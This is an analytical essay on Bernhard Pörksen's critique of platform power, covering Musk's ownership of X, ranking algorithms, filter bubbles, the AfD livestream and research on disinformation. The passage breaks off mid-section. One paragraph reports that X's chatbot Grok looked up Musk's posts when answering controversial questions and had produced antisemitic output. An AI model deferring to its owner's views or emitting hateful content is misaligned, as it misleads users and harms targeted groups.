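# Bernhard Pörksen on platform power, Elon Musk's X and regulating digital publics

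## Who Pörksen is and how he explains the digital public sphere

Bernhard Pörksen (born 1969) is a German media scholar who holds a chair at the University of Tübingen and often comments in the German-language press and on television. He studies the public sphere (*Öffentlichkeit*), the shared space of media and conversation in which a society debates matters of common concern. He argues that this space must not become the private property of the owners of large platforms such as X, Facebook or TikTok, which distribute users' posts and decide who sees them. His clearest example is X, which Elon Musk bought in 2022, when it was still called Twitter. The argument grew out of his earlier work on scandal, outrage and disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive people).

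Pörksen studied German, journalism and biology in Hamburg and worked as a newspaper journalist. His doctoral thesis, *Die Konstruktion von Feindbildern* ("The construction of enemy images"), examined the language neo-Nazi media use to create an image of an enemy. After posts in Greifswald and Hamburg, he was offered the Tübingen chair in 2008. He has also written extensively on constructivism, the view that people build their picture of reality rather than simply receive it, including a book of conversations with the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster titled "Truth is the invention of a liar". That background is awkward for a critic of disinformation, who needs some standard for calling a claim false. Helmut Johach's *Review Bernhard Pörksen* (2019) quotes the view Pörksen settled on, that truth is a construct and bound to its time, but by no means arbitrary.

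His work on digital media starts with scandal. In *Der entfesselte Skandal* ("The unleashed scandal"), Pörksen and Detel (2012) argued that anybody can now set off a scandal or become its target. The classical mass media had looked for prominent people with a long way to fall, but online scandals no longer require such a target. In the essay *Die Empörungsgesellschaft* ("The outrage society"), Pörksen described a shift from "media democracy" to "outrage democracy", in which scandal is a constant threat. He developed this diagnosis most fully in *Die große Gereiztheit* ("The great irritability", 2018), published in an expanded English translation as *Digital Fever* (2022).

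### One rumour and five crises

The German title comes from a chapter of Thomas Mann's *The Magic Mountain*, in which the patients of a Swiss sanatorium start quarrelling just before the First World War, affected by a mood they cannot shut out. Pörksen thinks networked societies are in a similar state. He opens with a case from Berlin.

In January 2016 a 13-year-old girl from a Russian-German family, missing for 30 hours, told her mother that three foreign-looking men had abducted and raped her. She had in fact spent the night at a friend's home, apparently afraid of a meeting at her school. Within two days the story was circulating on Facebook and Twitter among Russian speakers in Germany, with the addition that politicians and media were covering it up. Pörksen (2021), in the paperback of *Die große Gereiztheit*, follows it from there. A crowd broke windows at a refugee shelter and a guard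 was hurt. Russia's most popular television channel took up the story on 16 January, some 700 people demonstrated outside the Chancellery in Berlin, and on 26 January the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, accused the German authorities of not really pursuing the crime. A few days later the prosecutors announced that the girl had invented it. (Investigators did find an earlier and separate offence against her by two other men, which muddied the case further.)

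Pörksen blames what he calls "indiscreet media". He uses "indiscreet" in two senses. Digital media make it easy to publish what was private, and they join spheres of life that used to be separate, so that the young and the old, or locals and a foreign government, see the same material at the same time. Toader (2025), in *Book Review Digital Fever*, highlights Pörksen's English phrase for the result, "integrative confrontation". Pörksen derives five crises from it.

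Pörksen sees the crisis of truth as a loss of confidence in what is genuine. Faked pictures, paid trolls and invented profiles make every document suspect, whereas the older media order, with its powerful editors and fairly stable documents, had quietly supported people's trust. He compares the internet user to the judge in a Turing test, who exchanges messages with an unseen partner and has to decide whether it is human. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy had passed the test. But Pörksen does not accept that an age of facts has given way to a "post-factual" one. As Johach summarises him, false reports are old, but they now spread faster and are more easily separated from their source.

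In the crisis of discourse, journalists lose influence over what is acceptable to say in public, and people can easily find an audience for hateful or fringe messages. The Berlin rumour, for example, moved from the edge of the public sphere to an exchange between two foreign ministers. The crisis of authority mainly concerns politicians. Their standing used to depend on keeping their distance, staging their appearances without disruption and touching up their past, and anyone with a smartphone can now undermine all of that. Pörksen asks, without answering, whether the public will come to prefer leaders who impress people by ignoring moral standards.

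*Digital Fever* uses "the crisis of cosiness" to mean that people are no longer left in peace. Local conflicts escalate far beyond their setting, and people come across livestreamed attacks or torture videos without looking for them. The last crisis is one of reputation, in which complete unknowns become objects of mass attention. The Berlin girl is again an example, because the whole world could watch her being caught in a lie. Pörksen calls this crisis two-faced, because the same means also allow victims to expose the people who harmed them.

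The five overlap heavily. One rumour illustrates at least three of them, so they are probably better read as aspects of a single change than as separate conditions. The evidence is a series of striking cases, mostly American, as Johach notes, and such cases can show that something happens but not how often. The Berlin story is slightly odd evidence for the power of networks, since Pörksen himself reports that a national television channel did much of the spreading. He also rejects any theory that technology dictates behaviour, and compares media environments to a flexible corset inside which people can still act responsibly or irresponsibly.

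### From the newsroom to the ranking software

In media studies, a gatekeeper is whoever decides what reaches the public. For most of the twentieth century, that meant editors. Their power was considerable, but readers knew who held it. Someone who thought a front page unfair could complain to the newspaper's editor or, in Germany, to the Press Council.

In his preface of spring 2021, Pörksen declares the time of "Gatekeeper-Gemütlichkeit" (cosy gatekeeping) over. Journalists can no longer decide alone what is interesting and relevant. He adds a "fifth" estate to the press as the fourth, the networked many, who raise subjects and attack or defend people on their own account. He sees this partly as democratisation, but a few companies have at the same time built monopolies in public space that he considers unprecedented in media history. They reward what is interesting over what is relevant,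 on the motto "was emotionalisiert, funktioniert" (what stirs emotion works), because emotion holds attention. Attentive users leave traces of data that the companies can analyse and sell to advertisers.

So selection has not gone away. Much of it has passed to recommender algorithms, the software that selects and ranks the posts each user sees. Designs differ, but the usual procedure runs roughly like this:

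1. The software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers whose posts similar users have liked.
2. For each candidate it estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, share it or linger on it. The estimates rest on what this user and others have done before.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results to get a score.
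4. It sorts the posts by score, after some filtering, and shows the top of the list.
5. It records what the user does next, and the record feeds the next round of estimates.

A platform company can change which posts come first by changing one number, as an invented example shows. Suppose a calm post has a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, while a provocative post has a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a reply. If likes and replies each count once, the calm post scores 0.11 and the provocative one 0.09, so the calm post comes first. If the company counts a reply ten times as much as a like, the scores become 0.20 and 0.54, and the provocative post comes first. The company has not deleted anything or written an opinion into the software, and users see only the feed, not the changed number.

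*Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), a study of news recommendation, describes such systems as favouring "relevance" at the expense of diversity, where relevance means a match with the user's past behaviour. When Pörksen complains that platforms neglect relevance, he means nearly the opposite, importance to the public, which editors are supposed to judge. A score of the kind above includes public importance only if the company adds a term for it.

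Pörksen regards platform power as hidden in this sense, which is why he wants the companies to disclose the principles by which they select. Johach agrees that their algorithmic filtering and private monopoly give them enormous power, and that it hardly shows in daily use. It becomes visible only when something goes wrong, as in the scandal over the Facebook data that reached Cambridge Analytica. But he finds that the book puts so much weight on the autonomy and responsibility of individuals that its criticism of the institutions behind social media falls somewhat short. That seems a fair criticism of the 2018 book, since four of its five crises could be described almost without mentioning who owns the networks.

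### Filter clash and filter bubble

Pörksen argues that digital networks produce a "filter clash", in which world views become visible to one another and collide. He contrasts this with the "filter bubble", a term the activist Eli Pariser popularised in 2011 for the fear that software that learns from past behaviour will show users mainly what fits their existing beliefs and so narrow their view of the world. Pörksen thinks this is wrong, at least for people who live in a network, because they can withdraw into a circle that confirms their views but cannot keep everyone else's circle out of sight. The youth magazine fluter explains the filter clash as a collision between perspectives on reality that would never have met before. Pörksen attributes people's irritation to this contact, since in a filter bubble they would be ignorant of the other side and fairly calm.

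Research has mostly supported Pörksen's view of filter bubbles. The media lawyer Stephan Dreyer says in Leibniz-HBI's *Are We All Living in a Filter Bubble?* (2025) that researchers have demonstrated them only for a very small part of the population. The social psychologist Nicole Krämer went further in *Die Algorithmen sind wir* (2021), saying that most people encounter views that differ from their own more often online than offline. She made an exception for fringe groups, which she believed grow more extreme on social networks, and she wanted the platforms to act against that.

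*A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) reviews the measurements behind such statements and calls the evidence mixed. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic found in 2015 that Facebook's ranking reduced users' contact with content from the other political side by 5 to 8 per cent, and that users' own choices reduced it more. A year later, Flaxman, Goel and Rao found that reaching news through search engines and social media went with greater ideological segregation, but also with more exposure to opposing views for a minority of users. Cause and effect are hard to separate because people who follow recommendations differ from people who ignore them. The companies could settle much of this by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the feed and comparing the results, but they rarely publish such tests. The selection therefore remains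 largely hidden from researchers as well as users.

What the software recommends also matters. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) cites a finding that accounts that used Twitter's suggestions of whom to follow ended up in more politically mixed networks than accounts that built theirs through social endorsement. The paper itself simulates two idealised recommenders. When the software recommends by content, simulated users tend to separate into camps first and polarise afterwards, and they enter echo chambers (groups that hear mostly their own opinion) faster. When it recommends by existing links, they more often polarise first. These results come from a model, but they count against treating "the algorithm" as one thing with one effect.

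All this supports the first half of Pörksen's thesis, that most people are not sealed off from opposing views. The second half, that contact with those views makes them irritable, needs different evidence, because exposure studies measure what people see but not whether it angers them, and people can scroll past opposing posts without reacting.

### Stuck in digital puberty

Pörksen has always insisted that he is not a pessimist about the internet. In 2018 he described the present as a "mental puberty" in the handling of new possibilities, with growing pains. He contrasted this with his ideal of an "editorial society", in which everyone learns the standards of good journalism. The 2021 preface describes people as "medienmächtig, aber noch nicht medienmündig", meaning that they have the power of a publisher but not yet the maturity. Both descriptions suggest that the immaturity is temporary.

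His book *Zuhören* ("Listening", 2025) discusses what individuals can do in the meantime. In Ö1's *Bernhard Pörksen, Medienwissenschaftler und Autor* (2026), an Austrian radio conversation with Birgit Dalheimer, he called listening the "silent superpower of communication". The programme's summary describes real listening as democracy on a small scale and as an acceptance of difference. Listening is a sensible answer to the filter clash if the problem is that people see each other constantly and understand each other badly, but it doesn't change how the platforms' software ranks content.

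By the autumn he sounded less hopeful. The headline of Kathrin Zinser's interview with him in the Stuttgarter Zeitung of 5 October 2026, *Medienforscher zieht im Interview düstere Bilanz*, also quotes him as saying "Wir stecken fest in der digitalen Pubertät" (we are stuck in digital puberty). The phrase "gloomy assessment" in the headline is the newspaper's. Its summary reports him as saying that society is helpless and overwhelmed in the face of disinformation and powerful tech companies. In 2018 he had described digital puberty as a phase, and the platforms' duties came third among his remedies, after a new school subject and a more open journalism.

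## Whether the public sphere may be privately owned: the case of Musk's X

By November 2024 ownership had moved to the centre of Pörksen's criticism. Donald Trump had just won the US presidential election and was bringing Musk into his team as an adviser. Marietta Slomka, who presents the evening news programme *heute journal* on the German public broadcaster ZDF, interviewed Pörksen about it, and ZDF published a text on 18 November. His argument runs roughly like this:

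1. Musk combines great wealth with power over media, because he owns X, and he is now gaining political power as well.
2. Democracy depends on the separation of powers, which depends on keeping different spheres apart.
3. If the spheres merge, an "Unternehmer-Oligarchie" (entrepreneurial oligarchy) could emerge, meaning rule by a very few powerful company owners.
4. The public sphere must therefore not become private property in this way.
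5. But no institution has the force to stop it.

Pörksen qualified his point about oligarchy but not his point about property. His evidence was the state of X since Musk bought it. He said that racist and antisemitic posts, attacks on trans people and conspiracy myths stay up, or Musk promotes them himself, and that Musk had made his engineers favour his own posts. He added that other billionaires also buy media or finance politicians. Johach had found the 2018 book too mild about the institutions behind social media, and the interview partly meets that complaint.

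### What Musk owns

Musk bought Twitter for 44 billion dollars in late October 2022. According to Fuchs in *Elon Musk's Twitter Capitalism*, the platform then had more than 430 million monthly users, and Musk's account was the second most followed, after Barack Obama's. The Conversation's *Elon Musk's team up with Donald Trump is different* reports that two years later he had over 205 million followers, more than any other individual on the platform.

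Since then Musk has tied X more closely to his other businesses. His AI company, xAI, took over X in March 2025, and xAI has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, as International Business Times UK mentions in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). The link with xAI probably matters most for public debate, because xAI makes Grok, the chatbot that answers users' questions on X. In July 2025 the researcher Simon Willison discovered that Grok was looking up Musk's posts when users asked about controversial subjects. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) treats this as more revealing than the antisemitic output that had put Grok in the news the week before. So the first step of Pörksen's argument, at least on wealth and media, is stronger now than when he made it.

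### Separation of powers outside the state

The separation of powers usually refers to branches of the state. *Systemsprenger* (2026), a study by the Berlin foreign-policy institute SWP, uses the term this way when it describes Trump governing by decree and ignoring accepted limits on the executive. Musk's ownership of X does not violate the separation of powers in this sense, because a platform owner is not a branch of government and no constitution gives parliament or the courts a matching power to balance his.

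To apply the idea to society, Pörksen needs a reason why power won in one sphere should not bring power in another. The political theorist Michael Walzer offered one in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that money, office and honour each have their own proper grounds, and that injustice begins when someone who holds one of them can use it to take the others. Someone may use money to buy a yacht, for example, but not a vote or a verdict. On this view, Musk's wealth is less of a problem than how easily he can convert it into other kinds of power. The communication scholar Christoph Neuberger describes the same conversion without the moral theory. According to Forum Medienzukunft (2025), he told a German media conference that economic, political and journalistic power convert into one another, which strengthens power over opinion, and that regulators lack an approach to this.

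In *Musk Reinvented Platform Power. We Should Take Heed*, Magalhães (2024) argues that X earned Musk political capital with far-right politicians, which could bring his companies far more than the 44 billion dollars he paid for the platform. On this view, a platform can be a good investment even if it loses money.

However, a complete separation is neither possible nor desirable. Newspapers depend partly on advertising, and people often enter politics from business, unions and television. Pörksen's premise needs a threshold, which he did not give. German law has one for state influence over the media. In 2014 the Federal Constitutional Court limited politicians and other representatives close to the state to a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. German law has no equally clear rule on a media owner's influence over government.

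### Is it an oligarchy?

Musk's formal role in government was brief. Trump appointed him a "special government employee" to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body set up to cut federal spending and staff. *Disruption or Democracy* (2025) even called him a de facto shadow president. By early April 2025, commentators were already discussing his withdrawal, and George Washington University (2025) lists a German television interview of 6 June about the dispute between Trump and his "former advisor". It is not obvious that an oligarch rules if the president can part with him within months.

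In SCRIPTS's *Jessica Gienow-Hecht on Elon Musk's departure from the U.S. government* (2025), the historian doubted that leaving would reduce Musk's influence, pointing to his long political alignment with Trump. Events in October 2026 support her, though they have little to do with X. For about ten days, Ukrainian authorities could make only limited use of Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. Gigold (2026) recounts what followed in *Elon Musk, der gefährlichste Mensch der Welt*, a personal newsletter that draws on press reports. Musk said that the US military controlled the system, but both the defence secretary and Trump contradicted him. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Musk had ordered the restriction himself, and later that Trump had telephoned to ask him to lift it. Musk then said instead that Ukraine had broken the terms of use.

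If the newspaper's account is right, an elected president had to ask a company owner for a favour during a war. That is a better example of private power over the state than anything Musk did at DOGE, where the president could dismiss him at any time. It also suggests that Pörksen's premise gave too much weight to the move into the White House. Verfassungsblog's *Muskism Proposes Something More Like Social War* (2026) describes Musk's power as still growing, and cites his attempts to intervene in elections and governments' dependence on his companies.

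Pörksen said an oligarchy "could" emerge, and the evidence supports that possibility but does not show that rule by a few owners is already a settled system. Silvio Berlusconi governed Italy while his family's company owned its main private television channels, and voters still turned him out in 2006.

### Press barons and platform owners

Twitter was private property long before Musk bought it. CAIS's *The planned takeover of Twitter by Elon Musk* (2022) summarises the political scientist Christoph Bieber as saying in April 2022 that users perceived Twitter as a public although it was a commercial space. Newspapers are also private property, and hardly anybody wants to nationalise them. Pörksen's conclusion therefore depends mostly on the words "in this way".

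Rich media owners have long promoted their own views. CJR's *Journalism in the Age of Techno-Kings* (2026) names Henry Ford as Musk's forerunner, a carmaker who owned a newspaper and pushed reactionary views on the public. Rupert Murdoch's papers and channels have taken sides in elections for decades. Axel Springer, the German publisher of Bild and Die Welt, printed Musk's endorsement of a German party, discussed below.

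But a newspaper owner mostly controls what his own staff publish. Everyone can read a hostile front page, and readers who dislike it can buy a rival paper that he has no hand in. A platform owner also controls how far his opponents' words travel. Magalhães argues that politicians on Twitter were no longer Musk's clients but his subjects, because he partly controlled their public voice. Stray (2026), in *What Are the Politics of a Platform*, lists the means available to such owners, including design, algorithms, moderation and payments to users, and adds that owners can see better than anyone else how these interact.

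The law also treats the two differently. The Conversation points out that Musk needs no broadcasting licence for X. In *Murdoch to Musk*, Ricketson and Dodd (2024) think he is potentially more dangerous than the older moguls, partly because he often operates beyond regulators' reach.

Pörksen said on a podcast of the Munich media conference Medientage, also in November 2024, that Musk could afford to lose three to five million dollars a day on X. Press owners have also subsidised newspapers for the sake of influence, so the difference is a matter of degree. Still, in Magalhães's view, Musk overturned observers' assumption that platform owners would avoid open partisanship because they needed as many users as possible to sell as many advertisements as possible.

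### "The Great Sysop"

"The Great Sysop", by João C. Magalhães, Clara Iglesias Keller and Robert Gorwa in *New Media & Society*, is the most systematic account of what Musk did with his ownership. Sysops, or system operators, ran early online bulletin boards and could throw anyone off them. The researchers assembled a dataset of more than 1,500 events in the company's transformation. According to *Musk's Twitter takeover highlights dangers of owner-dominated social media platforms* (Jones, 2026), these run from early 2022, before the purchase, to early 2025.

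The Weizenbaum Institute's *From Mainstream Platform to Far-Right Network* (2026) documents three processes. Musk simplified the system that governs speech on the platform, with political effect, concentrated decisions in his own hands, and reinterpreted safety mechanisms for political purposes. According to Magalhães's earlier essay, large platforms before 2022 ran sprawling private bureaucracies of moderators, safety staff and software. These made many mistakes and sometimes shielded the powerful, as when Facebook exempted 5.8 million users from its normal sanctions, but they did not set out to help one political side. Musk took the company private, cut the safety staff and tried to replace advertising income with subscriptions, which weakened the people who could have restrained him. He announced policy changes from his personal account and justified some of the major ones, such as Trump's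 return, with user polls that were easy to manipulate.

The researchers call the result "platform illiberalism". Inside the company, an owner changes how speech is controlled in ways familiar from illiberal governments, praising free speech while weakening the standards that protected it. He also uses the platform to support illiberal politicians outside the company. They compare such an owner to leaders like Viktor Orbán, who kept liberal institutions in place but turned them to other uses. Magalhães concedes that platforms are not governments, and X cannot imprison or tax anyone.

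The study is a record of events, so it is good evidence about who took decisions and by what procedure. On those points it gives Pörksen's "in this way" a fairly exact meaning: one person rules by decree where an organisation used to follow written rules. The study is weaker evidence about consequences. The Weizenbaum Institute also reports the conclusion that the changes contribute to strengthening far-right projects worldwide, but a list of company decisions cannot establish a claim about voters and movements.

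### The case for Musk's ownership

When Musk bought the company, he promised more openness. In a statement reproduced in Social Media Watchblog's *10 Dinge, die du über Twitter und Elon Musk wissen solltest*, he spoke of "making the algorithms open source to increase trust", defeating spam bots and verifying that users are human. His defenders mostly point instead to what platforms did before he took over. Pirate Wires' *The Closure of the Internet* (2026) recalls "the rise of political censorship in the 2010s", when platforms suppressed or banned tens of millions of accounts, including a US president's, with help from the US government, the EU and campaign groups.

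In Germany the argument concerns the established media. The spiked article *Elon Musk's AfD livestream has sent the German elites into meltdown* (2025) says, "If any party has been disadvantaged by media coverage, it's the AfD" (Alternative for Germany, the far-right party Musk supports). It cites a 2020 survey in which 92 per cent of trainees at the public broadcaster ARD favoured the Greens, the Left Party or the Social Democrats, and at least 90 reports from rallies against the AfD in which supposedly ordinary citizens turned out to be active in mainstream parties. Hungarian Conservative's *Musk Urges Germans to 'Get Behind' AfD* (2025) says Musk gave the party a platform "which they should rightfully have".

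The party preferences of trainees don't measure coverage, and the rally reports are a complaint about sourcing. But the defenders do have a point, because if the public sphere must not be private property, as Pörksen holds, then Twitter's previous owners, whose staff shut out a sitting president, should not have owned it either. Grisold, writing on media ownership a few weeks after Musk's purchase, recalls that American courts rejected a suit over such exclusion because a private company may bar whomever it likes. For Grisold, that right matters far more when a few platforms shape public communication, whoever owns them.

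Musk's own record makes this defence less convincing. In *Elon Musk Has Too Much Power*, a column for the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, Proschofsky (2024) cites a New York Times report that X removed content at the request of Trump's campaign. An owner who opposed all censorship would have refused. Musk's defenders can fairly say that he let in people whom others had kept out, but this changes who benefits from the owner's discretion without reducing it.

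### The conversation with Alice Weidel

On 20 December 2024, two months before Germany's federal election, Musk wrote on X that only the AfD could save the country. Nine days later the Sunday edition of Die Welt, a Springer newspaper, printed his endorsement of the party beside a rebuttal by the paper's incoming editor-in-chief. On 9 January 2025 he hosted Alice Weidel, the AfD's candidate for chancellor, in a live audio conversation on X. He billed her as the "leading candidate to run Germany", but her party was second in the polls at around 20 per cent, according to DW's *Main takeaways from Musk and Weidel's X talk* (2025).

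About 200,000 people tuned in to the 75-minute conversation, according to the conservative American blog Legal Insurrection's *Germany* (2025). The main evening news on German television has a much larger audience. Commentators in DW's *Elon Musk praises Alice Weidel's far-right AfD in X chat* (2025) doubted that the conversation had helped Weidel as much as she hoped. Thorsten Benner, of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, had said in Die Zeit's *I Recommend a Defiant Composure* (2025), the day before the conversation, that few Germans would vote AfD because of Musk. He was at least as worried about Springer, and called its decision to print Musk's endorsement a milestone in normalising the party. On 23 February the AfD won 20.8 per cent of the vote, close to where it had stood before the conversation.

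Leibniz-HBI's *Flood the Zone with Shit* finds an effect elsewhere, linking the high media visibility of Weidel and the AfD during the campaign decisively to Musk's support. Much of the attention therefore came through the editors whose influence he was supposed to have replaced, similar to how television spread the Berlin rumour of 2016. The episode supports Pörksen's claim that a platform owner can act as a participant in another country's election, but gives little support to the idea that an owner can deliver votes. Musk has continued to involve himself in European politics. Euronews (2026) reported in June on a row between him and ZDF, and described him as a backer of several far-right parties in Europe.

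### Why leaving does not settle it

Users of X can close their accounts more easily than citizens can leave an illiberal state, and many closed them after the American election. Reuters Institute's *These reporters wrote a book on Musk's Twitter takeover* reports that over 5.5 million people joined the rival network Bluesky in the weeks after 5 November 2024, bringing it to more than 22 million users. If people stay on X by choice, Pörksen's talk of private property in the public sphere may seem exaggerated.

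But it is hard to leave a platform on one's own. Suppose 100 technology writers all prefer Bluesky, but each wants to be where at least half of the others are. If ten leave on principle, they lose their audience and the other ninety have no reason to follow, whereas if sixty left on the same day, the rest would go too. Something like the first case seems to have happened. Fehrensen (2026), in *Rückkehr zu X*, reports that the prominent American technology writers Casey Newton and John Gruber have returned to X because the people who matter in their field never left. He concludes that individual boycotts do not break a platform's monopoly and mainly make those who take a stand less relevant.

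The German government gave a similar reason for staying on X: it could not otherwise reach large numbers of voters or particular groups of them. Verfassungsblog's *Reichweite reicht nicht* (2025) rejects that as a constitutional argument, but it seems to describe the government's incentives accurately. Magalhães adds that if conservatives treat X as their natural habitat, it remains influential even after everyone else has left.

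Being free to leave X also does not help people who never used it. German voters without an account still encountered Musk's conversation with Weidel in newspapers and on television, and they still live under whatever government the election produced. Freedom to leave is a fair answer to users who dislike the service, but Pörksen's criticism concerns the public as a whole, which people cannot leave.

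### Who could stop it

The last step in Pörksen's argument, that no institution has the necessary force, fits the United States best. Magalhães points out that partisan moderation is legal there, and that the politicians who benefit from it would control the state bodies able to contest it. Europe does have a regulator and a law, and Pörksen wants the EU to hold to its standards.

His principle also leaves open who should own the public sphere if Musk should not. Fuchs proposes turning the internet into a public service. This would remove the private owner, but a government could then be tempted to use the platform as Musk has used X. The court's limit on state representatives at ZDF was meant to contain this danger. Pörksen called the matter a problem of organisation, and his objection does not commit him to public ownership. Rules that bind a private owner could also meet his objection,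 if someone can enforce them.

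## What he says about amplification and disinformation, and what research shows

Pörksen makes three factual claims about X and digital media that need different kinds of evidence. He says that Musk changed X's ranking software to favour himself, that platforms leave hateful and false posts up or even promote them, and that digital tools now let anyone manipulate the public. Changes to the software are easier to establish than their effect on voters, and Musk could have rigged the feed without changing any votes.

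### Did Musk's engineers favour his posts?

In the ZDF interview, Pörksen said Musk had forced his engineers ("seine Ingenieure gezwungen") to prioritise his own posts and marginalise those of others. He called this the "Ernstfall", roughly the moment when a feared danger becomes real.

The charge that Musk had his own posts boosted goes back to a February 2023 report in Platformer, Casey Newton's newsletter. During the Super Bowl, President Biden's post about the game had drawn about 29 million views and Musk's about 9 million. According to Platformer, Musk flew back to San Francisco and threatened to fire his remaining engineers, and about 80 people worked on the problem. They let his posts bypass the usual filters and multiplied the posts' ranking scores by 1,000. Many users then found their feeds full of his posts. Days later, Musk denied that his posts had received an abnormal boost.

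If the report is accurate, "forced" is a fair word. But the evidence for the episode is largely one newsletter's account from inside the company, though the charge is now widely repeated. *How Elon Musk is looking for lies and spreading them*, a Ukrainian analysis, attributes it to "the American media", and Tech Policy Press' *Echoes of Power* mentions the tweaked algorithm in parentheses. There is some separate support for the other half of Pörksen's sentence, about marginalising others. In August 2023 the Washington Post found that X was delaying links to the New York Times and to rival networks by about five seconds.

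The evidence for 2024 is statistical. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian researchers, compared engagement with Musk's account and with other prominent political accounts before and after mid-July. Views of Musk's posts rose by about 138 per cent and reposts by about 238 per cent, more than for the comparison accounts. The researchers suspected algorithmic amplification, meaning that the recommender algorithm was giving his posts extra reach. However, the increase began around 13 July, the day a gunman shot at Trump and Musk endorsed him. These events gave people reason to look at Musk's account, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase came from their interest and how much from any change in the algorithm.

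An owner with more than 200 million followers can also give someone reach without changing the code. HIIG's *Do Alice Weidel and the AfD benefit from Musk’s attention on X?* (2025) notes that Weidel's reach on X rose significantly while Musk was promoting her party. Reposts alone could produce such a rise, so it is consistent with Pörksen's charge but doesn't support it the way the 2023 episode does.

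### What the feed does to political opinions

In August 2025 Pörksen told the podcast of the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, that posts spread more easily on X and Facebook the more outrage they can provoke (bpb transcript, *Streitkultur*, 2025). Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter in February 2023 by comparing what the algorithm showed about 800 users with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent expressed hostility towards the other political side, against 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them. Pörksen is right about the direction of the effect, though anger was already common in the chronological feed.

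The most direct experiment on opinions appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya recruited nearly 5,000 active American users in 2023 and assigned them at random to X's algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions to the right:

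- They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime.
- They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable.
- They were 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. According to the researchers, this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. The researchers found no significant change in party identification or in hostility between the parties.

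This is stronger evidence for political influence than Pörksen offered, but it doesn't show that Musk intended the tilt. Twitter's researchers reported in 2021, before Musk owned the company, that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries they studied, all except Germany.

A second experiment is relevant to Pörksen's older "filter clash" thesis, that networked people irritate one another. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ranked the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign, without the company's help. It moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hatred of the other party up or down. Feelings towards the other party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale, and people who saw less of this material also reported less anger and sadness. This provides some of the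 evidence that the thesis lacked. But the researchers varied hostile posts, not opposing views in general, so the irritation may come from abuse more than from contact with a different picture of the world.

### Hateful and false posts since the takeover

Pörksen told the bpb that Musk had turned Twitter into a "Jauchegrube" (cesspit). The best-known measurement of hate speech on the platform comes from a study by Hickey and colleagues, which *Big Tech gibt den Ton an* (Hase and Knöpfle, 2025) summarises for the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia. The study tracked hate speech from about 3.1 million accounts over 18 months in 2022 and 2023. After Musk bought the platform, the number of hateful posts per week rose by more than 50 per cent on average. Likes and shares of such posts also rose, which may mean that more people saw them. The study cannot show how much of the change Musk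 caused or what share of an ordinary feed is hateful, so it can't settle whether Pörksen's description fits the platform as a whole.

False content shows a similar pattern. Science Feedback's *Misinformation superspreaders are thriving on Musk-owned Twitter* tracked 490 accounts that had repeatedly published popular tweets linking to known misinformation. Their interactions per tweet rose by 42 per cent on average after Musk took control, while those of established news organisations fell by 6 per cent. But only 58 per cent of the 490 accounts gained interactions per tweet.

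idw's *Zunahme von Desinformation auf Twitter während Umbruchphasen* (2026) reports that the economic research institute ZEW in Mannheim and its university partners analysed 1.9 million English-language tweets and 6.5 million retweets about the war in Ukraine, from late March to mid-May 2023. The largest wave of disinformation came between 6 and 8 April, when Twitter lifted limits on the visibility of state-controlled media. Many of the accounts involved were older. On 28 October 2022, the day after Musk took control, more than 2,400 accounts that later spread disinformation were created, nearly 60 times the daily average.

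The co-author Raphaela Andres thinks this could point to a strategy, and the account dates do look deliberate. The April wave is harder to interpret because on 6 April American newspapers also revealed that secret Pentagon papers about the war were circulating online, some with altered casualty figures. That leak would have set off false claims under any rules.

X's main answer to such findings is Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections that appear under a post once enough raters who usually disagree find them helpful. In Cyprus Mail's *Musk and X are epicenter of US election misinformation, experts say* (2024), a company spokesperson called the notes more effective than traditional warning labels. But The Standard's *Musk's X ineffective against surge of US election misinformation, report says* cites a sample of 283 misleading election posts, 209 of which had no correction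 visible to all users. Hase and Knöpfle also describe a study of about 30,000 political tweets from July 2021 to March 2023, in which the system's rollout did not reduce likes and retweets of misleading posts. The study's suggested explanation is that corrections arrive after a post has already gone viral.

Pörksen tends not to distinguish between leaving content up and promoting it. The Bremen media scholar Christian Schwarzenegger makes that distinction in heise online's *The fact check works as badly as the video assistant in soccer*. He thinks an open society has to tolerate a great deal of lawful content, and that a platform's responsibility begins where it amplifies such content and profits from it. On that view, the results on ranking are more damaging to X than any count of bad posts.

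### One tweet and 1.2 billion views

On the Medientage podcast in November 2024, Pörksen gave an example of Musk's power: "Ein einzelner Desinformationen-Tweet, 1,2 Milliarden Mal abgerufen" (a single disinformation tweet, viewed 1.2 billion times). The figure is real, but it is not the view count of a single tweet.

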